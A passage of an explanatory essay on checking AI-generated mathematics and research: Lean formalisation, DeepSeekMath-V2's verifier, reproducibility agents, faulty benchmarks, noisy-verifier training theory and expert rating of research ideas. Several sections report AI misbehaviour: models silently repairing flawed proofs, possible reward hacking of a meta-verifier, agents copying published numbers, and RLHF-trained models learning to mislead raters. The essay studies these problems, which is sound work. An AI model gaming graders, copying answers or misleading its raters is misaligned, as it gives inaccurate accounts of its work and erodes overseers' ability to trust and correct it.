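A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium problem, whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Its model had constructed a flow that breaks down in finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. OpenAI released a paper in ordinary mathematical language and Lean code.

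Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean code. One lemma in the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it assumes more to reach the same conclusion, and its proof sums a different infinite series. A later bound on the effect of pressure also differs in form and proof. When they asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to compare the lemma with the code, it found the first mismatch in under four minutes.

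They use a much simpler example to show how this happens. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The "proof" wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean's acceptance showed that the theorem was true, but the original argument was still wrong. Rewarding an AI translator when its code runs encourages such silent repairs.

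Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the Navier–Stokes paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the code, provided its final statement is the right one. Mathematicians who want to learn a technique from the paper or borrow one of its lemmas have to check the paper themselves.

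Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical text is in general harder than the halting problem (predicting whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't give the share of real papers that a good translator would get wrong, which is what matters for a training signal.

### Training a judge of written proofs

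Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary language, so a judge that could read those proofs directly would be very useful. Rewarding correct final answers does not produce such a judge, because a model can reach the right answer through a bad argument, and many problems require a proof and have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. They instead trained a judge on proofs scored by experts.

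They collected 17,503 competition problems and had one of DeepSeek's own models write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The judge model, which they call the verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives its own score. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

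where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the expert's. A verifier that gives 1 to a proof worth 0.5 earns 0.5, and one that gives 1 to a proof worth 0 earns nothing. A second term, $R_{\text{format}}$, is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

This reward has a hole in it. A verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if the fault it describes is invented, because nothing checks the description. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's criticisms as well, and used these scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

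$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score with a made-up reason now receives little or no reward. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. Some of that gain could be reward hacking, because the verifier was trained to get higher ratings from the meta-verifier.

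The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof writer. Shao and colleagues noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tends to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily finds flaws. So they based 76% of the writer's reward on the proof and 24% on the writer's assessment of it. The self-assessment reward is the credit for matching the verifier's score, multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark for the quality of the analysis. If that mark is 1, the rewards are as follows.

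| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model receives a reward of 0.24 if it admits that its proof has failed, and 0 if it claims the failed proof is correct. Its best policy is to find and fix the errors before answering.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot and experts took longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues then automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether each reported fault was real. If the vote upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it upheld no faults, the proof received 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds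 of training, and quality checks found that they agreed well with expert judgement.

For its hardest tests, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, which is gold-medal standard. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These grades are better evidence than the comparison in which it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems, because its own verifier judged that comparison.

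Repeated checks catch only the verifier's random errors. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of gap, all 64 attempts will miss it, the automatic procedure will label the proof 1, and the next verifier will learn to accept such gaps. Lean does not have this weakness. Competition problems also have known, fairly short solutions, so good scores on them don't show how well the verifier would do on a fifty-page research paper.

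Google tried a language-model judge on papers of that kind. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) describes a trial for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in which authors could have a Gemini-based tool check their papers' correctness before submitting them. The organisers promised that taking part was optional and that the conference's reviewers would never see the output (Woodruff, *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*). Google reported that more than 80% of participants opted in, that the tool found problems ranging from typos to critical bugs in proofs, and that 97% of authors found the feedback helpful, according to PulseAugur's summary, *Google's Gemini AI offers automated feedback to theoretical computer scientists*.

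The 97% rating shows that authors liked the feedback, but not which errors the tool missed, since the authors missed them too. Authors can judge the objections they received well, because checking whether a named step fails is much easier than searching a long paper for an unknown fault. DeepSeek's meta-verifier works for the same reason. An author's answer to each objection could be a good training signal, better than general satisfaction.

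### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Only about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Two months earlier OpenAI had published ten results from one of its models, and according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), all ten came with a formal proof.

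Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the collection as raw research data and concedes that some results without Lean proofs may be faulty. OpenAI has promised corrections and more formalisations. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification.

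OpenAI made the first withdrawals within a day, removing three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error. The error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs and correct claims. OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae, relaying *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Three withdrawals is a low count, but it reflects only what was found in one day, so it is weak evidence about the error rate. Because one error can affect several manuscripts, errors in such a collection are not independent, and the 722 manuscripts should count as fewer than 722 independent results.

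Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs, which are the majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, not just their number. Alex Townsend of Cornell University, quoted in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

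That would have spared mathematicians some checking, but many of them also struggle to read the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible, a colleague recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work, and Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era for mathematics.

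Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a well-known advocate of Lean, went through 30 manuscripts close to his own field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. More formalisation would increase the number with Lean proofs, but judging which manuscripts were relevant took a number theorist's expertise.

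## Rerunning studies: automatic checks of empirical claims

A Lean proof contains everything a program needs to check it, but an empirical paper reports events that took place in a laboratory, a survey or a computing cluster. For those events, a program can check only what the authors saved. It can rerun their code, recompute their statistics from their data, and compare the results with the numbers in the paper.

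Suppose the laboratory behind the hypothetical mouse study publishes all 24 times on the rotating rod, with a script that calculates that the treated mice stayed on 10 seconds longer on average. If a program runs the script and also gets 10 seconds, it has reproduced the result, meaning that the same data gave the same answer. Replicating the result requires treating new mice. The program can't detect from the data file whether the laboratory left out two treated mice that fell off early. And as with the mild stimulant, a result can be both reproduced and replicated while the claim is false.

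These rates differ in practice too. According to *AI Reproducibility Crisis*, a blog post relaying reporting in *Nature*, researchers could reproduce more than 85% of 110 economics and political science papers from the original materials. Under other reasonable analyses, 72% of the statistically significant results stayed significant and in the same direction. About a quarter of the papers contained non-trivial coding errors. A separate project, SCORE, collected new data and replicated about half of the social-science studies it tested.

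### Reanalysing 180 social-science studies

Reanalysing 100 studies this way took one project 507 analysts and several years. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave the job to language models in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. They took 180 studies from SCORE's collection, published between 2009 and 2018, and wrote out one finding from each in plain language. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 received the finding, the paper and the data, but not the authors' code. It wrote its own analysis, ran it and reported whether the data supported the finding, pointed the other way or were inconclusive. It did this five times per study, starting from scratch each time, for at most $5 a run.

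To compare results from different fields, Holtdirk and colleagues converted them to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If treated mice stay on the rod for an average of 60 seconds, untreated mice for 50, and the standard deviation is 20 seconds, *d* is 0.5. They counted an effect as recovered if the model's average *d* over the five runs was within 0.05 of the published value, which for the mice means a difference of 9 to 11 seconds.

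For 11 studies, no run produced a usable effect size. In the other 169, the model reached the paper's conclusion 80% of the time, but it recovered the effect size in only 24%. A looser tolerance of 0.20 raised that to 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did somewhat better on effect sizes, at 34% and 31%, and about the same on conclusions. Some of the misses are weak evidence about the models' ability, because the original data for some studies were unavailable and the model had to use data from a replication, where effects are often weaker.

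The 80% figure shows that the models can usually carry out a sensible analysis. It doesn't measure how accurately they judge claims, because every finding came from a paper that reported it as supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%. Measuring how often the models catch false findings would require a set of studies known to be wrong.

Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of the usable studies. On these, Claude reached the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the human analysts in 83%. Effect sizes matched the published ones in 40% of cases for Claude and 28% for the human analysts. Claude's higher match rates don't make it the better analyst, because the human analysts could choose any analysis they could defend, while Claude's instructions tied it more closely to the paper. Claude's effect sizes correlated moderately with the published ones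 (0.46) and hardly at all with those of the human analysts (0.11).

The model still recovered 24% of effect sizes with the methods section removed, and 22% with only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the finding and the layout of the data are enough to point the model to one plausible analysis, after which further detail changes little. This helps someone who has only part of a paper, but a checker that gets the same answer without the methods section isn't really checking the methods. These studies may also have been in the models' training data. The results largely held up after a test of whether Claude could recall the effect sizes without the data, though that test can't rule out subtler help from training.

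Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) guard against copying more strictly in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. Their system extracts a description of the methods and passes it on with the data, so the agents that write the code never see the paper, its results or the original code. A program then compares the new tables with the published ones cell by cell.

The models made some errors that any human analyst would have noticed. In nine runs, an agent reported the result of one statistical test as if it came from another, which produced a *d* of about 40,000. The researchers caught this because they reviewed every value above 10. A similar error that turned 0.5 into 0.8 would have looked like a discrepancy in the paper.

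### Rerunning machine-learning papers

Machine learning should be the easiest empirical field to check, since its experiments already run on computers. SAI Labs, which the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan co-founded, tried to check the 168 papers chosen from 23,918 submissions for oral presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its agents listed each paper's main claims, downloaded the code, models and data, reran what they could and compared the results. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that 92 of the papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of those papers, as Inc. Russia also reports, and more than 80% in only eight.

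A fuller account in the Chinese press, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), reports the same two counts out of 105 completed reruns and adds details that make the result less dramatic. SAI reproduced 28 to 30% of the claims in the median paper, depending on the minimum number of claims required to include a paper. Leaving out experiments that SAI did not run, stopped early or could not fit on its hardware raises the median to between 42 and 50%, so part of the shortfall reflects SAI's computing budget. SAI estimates that a complete rerun would cost a median of about $8,900 per paper, with 17 papers costing more than $100,000 each and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million.

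Other failures did come from the papers. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another contained a table of scores from a judge model that appeared nowhere in the published code. Four relied on models that their owners have since taken offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments. More than a third of the 168 papers had no public code, so they could not be checked this way.

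The percentage of claims reproduced also depends on how an agent divides a paper into claims. A paper with one central claim and nine trivial ones can score 90% even if the central claim is not reproduced. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had a coding agent turn each claim into a target and work until it had recorded evidence for every target. Over 12 runs on four papers it matched all 158 targets, according to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, but repeated runs split the same paper into different targets and differed in how closely the numbers agreed.

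*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by fixing a single target for each paper before any agent starts. It uses 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and, for each one, the least resource-intensive experiment that still supports the main claim. For a paper on adapting image models, for example, the agent had to run an experiment that reached 79.42% accuracy, within a tolerance, on a standard set of satellite images. The best agent reached the target for 41% of papers with released code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it also had to write the code.

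Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, graded the runs. It traced each reported number back to the computation that produced it, recalculated some of the numbers from the saved files, and gave zero to any run that had copied its answer from the paper. Human graders scored the same runs without seeing the model's scores, and the model's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. F1 combines two shares: how many of the runs the model judged reproduced were also judged reproduced by the humans, and how many of the runs the humans judged reproduced the model also caught. If the two shares were equal, the humans would have rejected 18 of every 100 runs that the model judged reproduced.

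### When a rerun fails

A failed rerun can mean that the paper is wrong, that the agent made a mistake, or that the paper left something out. The evidence from RECLAIM suggests that the agents were mostly at fault. The best agent failed on 20 of the 34 papers in the easiest group, even though the researchers had confirmed that the materials for those papers were available. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing allowance, and in 63 of 400 runs the agent wrote out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The four models tested did not include the strongest from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so better agents would probably reproduce more results.

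However, Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun released code. Its makers included only papers whose results they already knew to be reproducible. Agents seem to do well when someone has made sure the materials work, which suggests that many of the failures elsewhere come from problems with the papers' materials.

Authors usually know why an attempt to reproduce their results might fail. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit that asked them. To have their papers published by the STAI-X 2026 conference, authors had to fill in a checklist for each table and figure, stating which command produced it, how long that took and what outsiders could not reproduce. An agent then tried to reproduce 133 results from 36 papers. It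 failed on 85, but for 68 of those it found nothing to ask of the authors. Private data or a very long experiment, for example, can prevent a full reproduction without giving the authors anything to fix. Of the 48 results the agent reproduced, three still needed a clarification or repair. Authors therefore had something to fix in 20% of the failures and about 6% of the successes, so a failure is a reason to look further but a poor basis for a verdict.

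Human reviewers approved 20 requests to authors, covering ten papers, and eventually closed them all, some without anyone having verified a full reproduction. The checklist also has a weakness as a signal, because authors who declare a limitation in advance are less likely to have to fix it. Dong and colleagues cite a test of a different tool, which assesses NeurIPS checklists. In that test, rewriting the explanations made the verdicts more favourable even though the papers stayed the same.

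Running several agents on the same paper gives some idea of how much the result depends on the agent. A public challenge described in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* set out to test the major claims of every paper at the conference, and in 19 days participants' coding agents covered 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266 and reported a false or contested claim in 23%, according to Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. According to Dong and colleagues, the organisers rechecked each report that a paper was wrong and withdrew one because the agent had compared running times in different units.

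Papers also leave out choices that specialists make without thinking. A Russian news report, *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), describes a test in which researchers analysed one astronomical dataset in 12 ways chosen in advance. The answers ran from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one analysis, which included a small correction to the stars' measured positions, matched the published value of about 2.70. The paper stated the correction, but the AI agents did not recognise that the result depended on it until they saw all 12 answers. Without that comparison, an agent could easily have reported an error in a sound paper. With so many defensible analyses available, an agent could also reach 2.70 by luck.

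Disputes over such choices get heated when the subject is political. In *The Coming Replication Revolution*, Pielke describes an anonymous AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by the inequality economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The audit listed 147 serious problems, but classed 94 as contested choices and only 53 as defects. Zucman called it an "AI hit job". The auditors released neither their code nor their data, so nobody could rerun the audit.

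### Errors in the answer key

Comparing a result with a reference value works only if the reference is right. Sebastian Pios, a chemist in Hangzhou, trained a model to predict boiling points, but its predictions kept differing from a reference database chemists had used for about 75 years. Qazinform reports that he assumed the model was wrong until he checked the original papers and found the mistakes in the database.

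The tests that developers use to rank AI models have the same trouble. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes the attached tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The 138 were about 28% of the benchmark, so at least about one in six of all its problems was faulty. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which may explain how they pass tests that reject correct solutions.

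FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, had even more errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, issued a corrected version (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*) that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

These errors matter more as models improve. Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 answers are wrong. A model that really gets half the questions right will be marked wrong on 525, but only 25 of those answers will actually be correct. A model that gets 98% right will be marked wrong on 69, and 49 of those answers will be correct. The benchmark is therefore a decent guide to the weaker model's mistakes, but most of the mistakes it records for the stronger model are errors in the benchmark.

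### Learning from a faulty verifier

Errors that spoil a ranking need not spoil training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out when a model still improves under GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same question, if the verifier makes mistakes. The outcome depends on two numbers: the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, called the true-positive rate (TPR), and the share of wrong answers that it accepts, called the false-positive rate (FPR). Their difference is

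$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Correct answers therefore earn TPR on average and wrong answers earn FPR, which puts the correct ones ahead by $J$. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, $\sigma$, so the lead becomes $J/\sigma$. If $p$ is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

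where $\eta$ sets the size of the training steps. The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, since there is then nothing to compare. Everything else apart from $J$ is positive. If $J$ is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards nothing. If it is zero, the model drifts. If it is below zero, the model gets steadily worse until all its answers are wrong.

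The table applies this to a model that currently gets 90% of its answers wrong. The speed is relative to training with a perfect verifier.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *J* | Verifier's accuracy | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 90% | 62% |
| 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 69% | 19% |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 66% | 0 |
| 2% | 4% | −0.02 | 87% | −3% |

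The judge in the second row is unreliable when true claims are rare, but it provides a good training signal. The verifier in the bottom row is 87% accurate because it rejects nearly everything, but it trains the model in the wrong direction. A verifier that is only 69% accurate provides a far better training signal.

Rad and colleagues sum up their result as "rate, not fate" because, as long as $J$ is positive, errors change how long training takes but not where it ends. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers eventually becomes inversely proportional to the square of training time, so cutting it to a tenth requires training about three times as long. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the share is inversely proportional to training time, and the same cut requires training ten times as long.

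They tested the prediction by training a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs and corrupting its rewards by known amounts. Accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. Other experiments fit the prediction less well. The Llama model that Gupta and Joshi describe, which collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped at random, had a $J$ of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, so it should have kept learning. The formula treats training as a smooth average over endless samples, but a real run is short and can become unstable.

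The model must also get some answers right at the start, and $J$ must be positive for the question being checked. If the answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts any answer that repeats the key's mistake, so $J$ is negative for that question no matter how good the verifier is on average.

The simple formula's most important assumption is that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones, except for the 1% of wrong answers that contain a certain trick, which it always accepts. The overall false-positive rate is about 10%, and $J$ is high, at 0.8. But under GRPO, each kind of answer becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, and answers with the trick get the highest reward. As they spread, the false-positive rate climbs towards 100%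 and $J$ falls to −0.1. Measuring $J$ before training would not have revealed this risk.

Assuming RECLAIM's grader made wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally often, it made about 13 of each in 396 runs, which gives a true-positive rate of 82%, a false-positive rate of 4% and a $J$ of 0.78. That would be more than enough for training if the errors were random. But agents take shortcuts even without being trained to. Dong and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents that lacked the materials to reproduce a result sometimes returned the number printed in the paper. Rewarding matches with published numbers would encourage more of this copying, and the grader would have to catch nearly all of it.

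### Experiments as the reward

The obvious way to stop a model from copying the published answer is to base its reward on the result of an experiment nobody has done before. Periodic Labs, a start-up founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, raised $300 million in 2025 to build automated laboratories that would let AI systems learn from experiments.

An experiment is also a faulty verifier, and $J$ measures how faulty it is. If a drug has a real effect of *d* = 0.5, a study with 12 mice per group has only about a 22% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. These rates give a $J$ of about 0.2. With 48 mice per group, the chance of detecting the effect rises to about 68% and $J$ to about 0.65. Chance errors like these only slow training down, so many small studies could in principle train a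 model as well as a few large ones.

Time is a harder limit than money. DeepSeek-R1 learned from 16 answers to each question, and the final stage of its training took 1,700 steps. Testing 16 proposed drugs for one question would require 384 mice. Even if a laboratory tested every drug for a given step at once, each step would last eight weeks and the whole stage about 260 years. Automated chemistry or work with cells can be much faster, and computer experiments are faster still, but 16 full reruns of a machine-learning paper would cost about $142,000 at SAI's median price.

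Some theories cannot be tested by any practical experiment when they are proposed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, gives the example of Copernicus, whose 1543 theory put the sun at the centre of the planets. It predicted the phases of Venus, which Galileo saw in 1610, but so did Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the sun circled the earth and the other planets circled the sun. Patel argues that someone who waited for a decisive observation would have waited until 1838, when astronomers measured the tiny yearly shift in the position of a star. (James Bradley found other evidence of the earth's motion in the 1720s, but that was still nearly two centuries after Copernicus.) Until then, a reward based on observations would have been about the same for both systems. Astronomers chose between them much sooner, using judgement that, as Patel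 points out, nobody knows how to write down as a rule.

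## Research ideas rated by human experts

Experts can apply judgement that they cannot write down as a rule, so developers can train a model on the scores that experts give to research ideas. Scoring a proposal takes about half an hour, while carrying it out can take months. The scores are a good signal only if they predict how the research turns out. A Stanford group tested this by having experts rate a set of ideas and then having other researchers carry some of them out.

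### Ideas on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 natural language processing researchers. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 rated ideas, with 24 doing both. Every idea was about prompting, or finding better ways to word a language model's instructions, and addressed one of seven topics, such as social bias or mathematics. The writers had ten days and earned $300, plus $1,000 for the five ideas that reviewers rated highest.

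The competing ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. For each topic it generated 4,000 rough ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then compared proposals in pairs, with a point for each winner, and the highest scorers went into the study. Si also picked a set of AI proposals by hand. To stop writing style from giving away the source, a language model rewrote every proposal, human or AI, in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the AI ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

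Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness (whether the method would beat existing ones) and overall quality. Across the 298 reviews, human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, Claude's top-ranked ideas 5.64 and the hand-picked ones 5.81. The AI ideas' lead in novelty held up in three statistical tests. They also scored somewhat higher on excitement and slightly lower on feasibility, though the feasibility gap could be due to chance. The experts may not have submitted their best work, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the experts ranked their submitted idea in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

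The experts' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). Training a model to raise the overall score would therefore teach it to propose exciting projects but do little to make them feasible.

The reviewers also disagreed often. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Conference reviewers, who see finished papers, reach 66 to 72% on the same measure. Language models were worse at predicting the experts' verdicts. The best of them, Claude making pairwise comparisons, reached 53.3%. Newer models may well do better, but Si and colleagues point out that high agreement would not be enough. A judge model could be more consistent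 than people because it relies on some irrelevant feature, which would replace random error with systematic error.

### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes the second stage, in which 43 researchers each carried out one of the ideas. The researchers chose their preferred topics, and the organisers then randomly assigned them 19 ideas written by people and 24 written by Claude, without revealing the source. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know the source either, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

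| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them. After both sets were tried, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on every measure and ended up lower, though with only 43 projects the final differences could be chance.

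Part of the fall is probably due to chance in which ideas were selected. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had unusually high initial ratings for expected effectiveness compared with the full sets of AI ideas, which averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas had slightly low initial ratings. Measured from the averages of the full sets, ratings still fell by about 1.4 points for the AI ideas and only 0.3 for the human ideas.

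Careless work on the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers rated the AI-idea and human-idea projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea and gave their code the same average mark. However, the researchers working on human ideas spent 113 hours on them, compared with 94 hours for those working on AI ideas.

The reviews suggest a simpler reason, which is that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. One thought an AI idea would deserve a place at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but added that they might not. Effectiveness scores correlated about equally with overall scores in both stages (0.64 and 0.65), but in the first stage reviewers were guessing at effectiveness. Once they saw the results, reviewers also noticed high computing requirements and missing comparisons with strong existing methods, problems they had almost entirely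 overlooked in the proposals.

### What a reward model would learn from the first ratings

Si and colleagues did not train a reward model on the first ratings, but comparing them with the second set gives a good idea of what such a model would have learned. The correlation between expected effectiveness and the effectiveness score after execution was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. With a correlation of 0.17, an idea rated one standard deviation above average before execution can be expected to score only about 0.17 standard deviations above average afterward. The correlation for the excitement of AI ideas was −0.32, so proposals that reviewers found more exciting tended to become less exciting papers.

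These samples are very small. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement between reviewers also pulls the measured correlations towards zero, and averaging over more reviewers would recover any information their opinions contain.

Reviewers rated the AI ideas 1.17 points higher than the human ideas on effectiveness before execution, but 0.66 points lower afterwards. Having more reviewers rate the ideas before execution would not fix the comparison. A reward model fitted to those ratings would still learn that whatever distinguishes Claude's proposals from people's makes an idea better. Training an idea generator with that reward model would produce more of those features, whether or not they help.

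Claude's proposals had also been selected, while the human ideas had not. Each person submitted one idea, but the AI ideas were chosen from about 200 per topic. Choosing the highest scorers from a large pool also favours ideas that were scored too high by mistake, as Gao and colleagues found with reward models. This would inflate the first ratings only if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes as the selector. Since Claude's rankings barely agreed with the reviewers', the effect was probably small for the ideas Claude chose. It could be larger for those chosen by hand by Si, an expert like the reviewers.

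Ratings of finished projects would be a better signal than ratings of proposals, but they cost far more. Each project cost roughly $2,900 before computing costs, which covered about 103 hours of work at $20 an hour, a $600 completion bonus, and four or five reviews at $50 each. Rating a proposal cost $50 to $100, for two to four reviews at $25 each. Si and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the known results of past experiments could eventually replace carrying out each idea, and do so cheaply.

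### When a model trains on approval

Nobody had trained Claude on these reviewers' scores. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how raters' accuracy changes after a model trains on a signal that imitates the raters' approval. The study used small models, Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model for code, each with about 7 billion parameters.

In two of the three setups, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Raters then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. One of these setups used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other used one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the third setup, the model wrote programs, which raters had ten minutes to check. Raters typically tried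 two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its programs passed the two easiest tests.

| Setup | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

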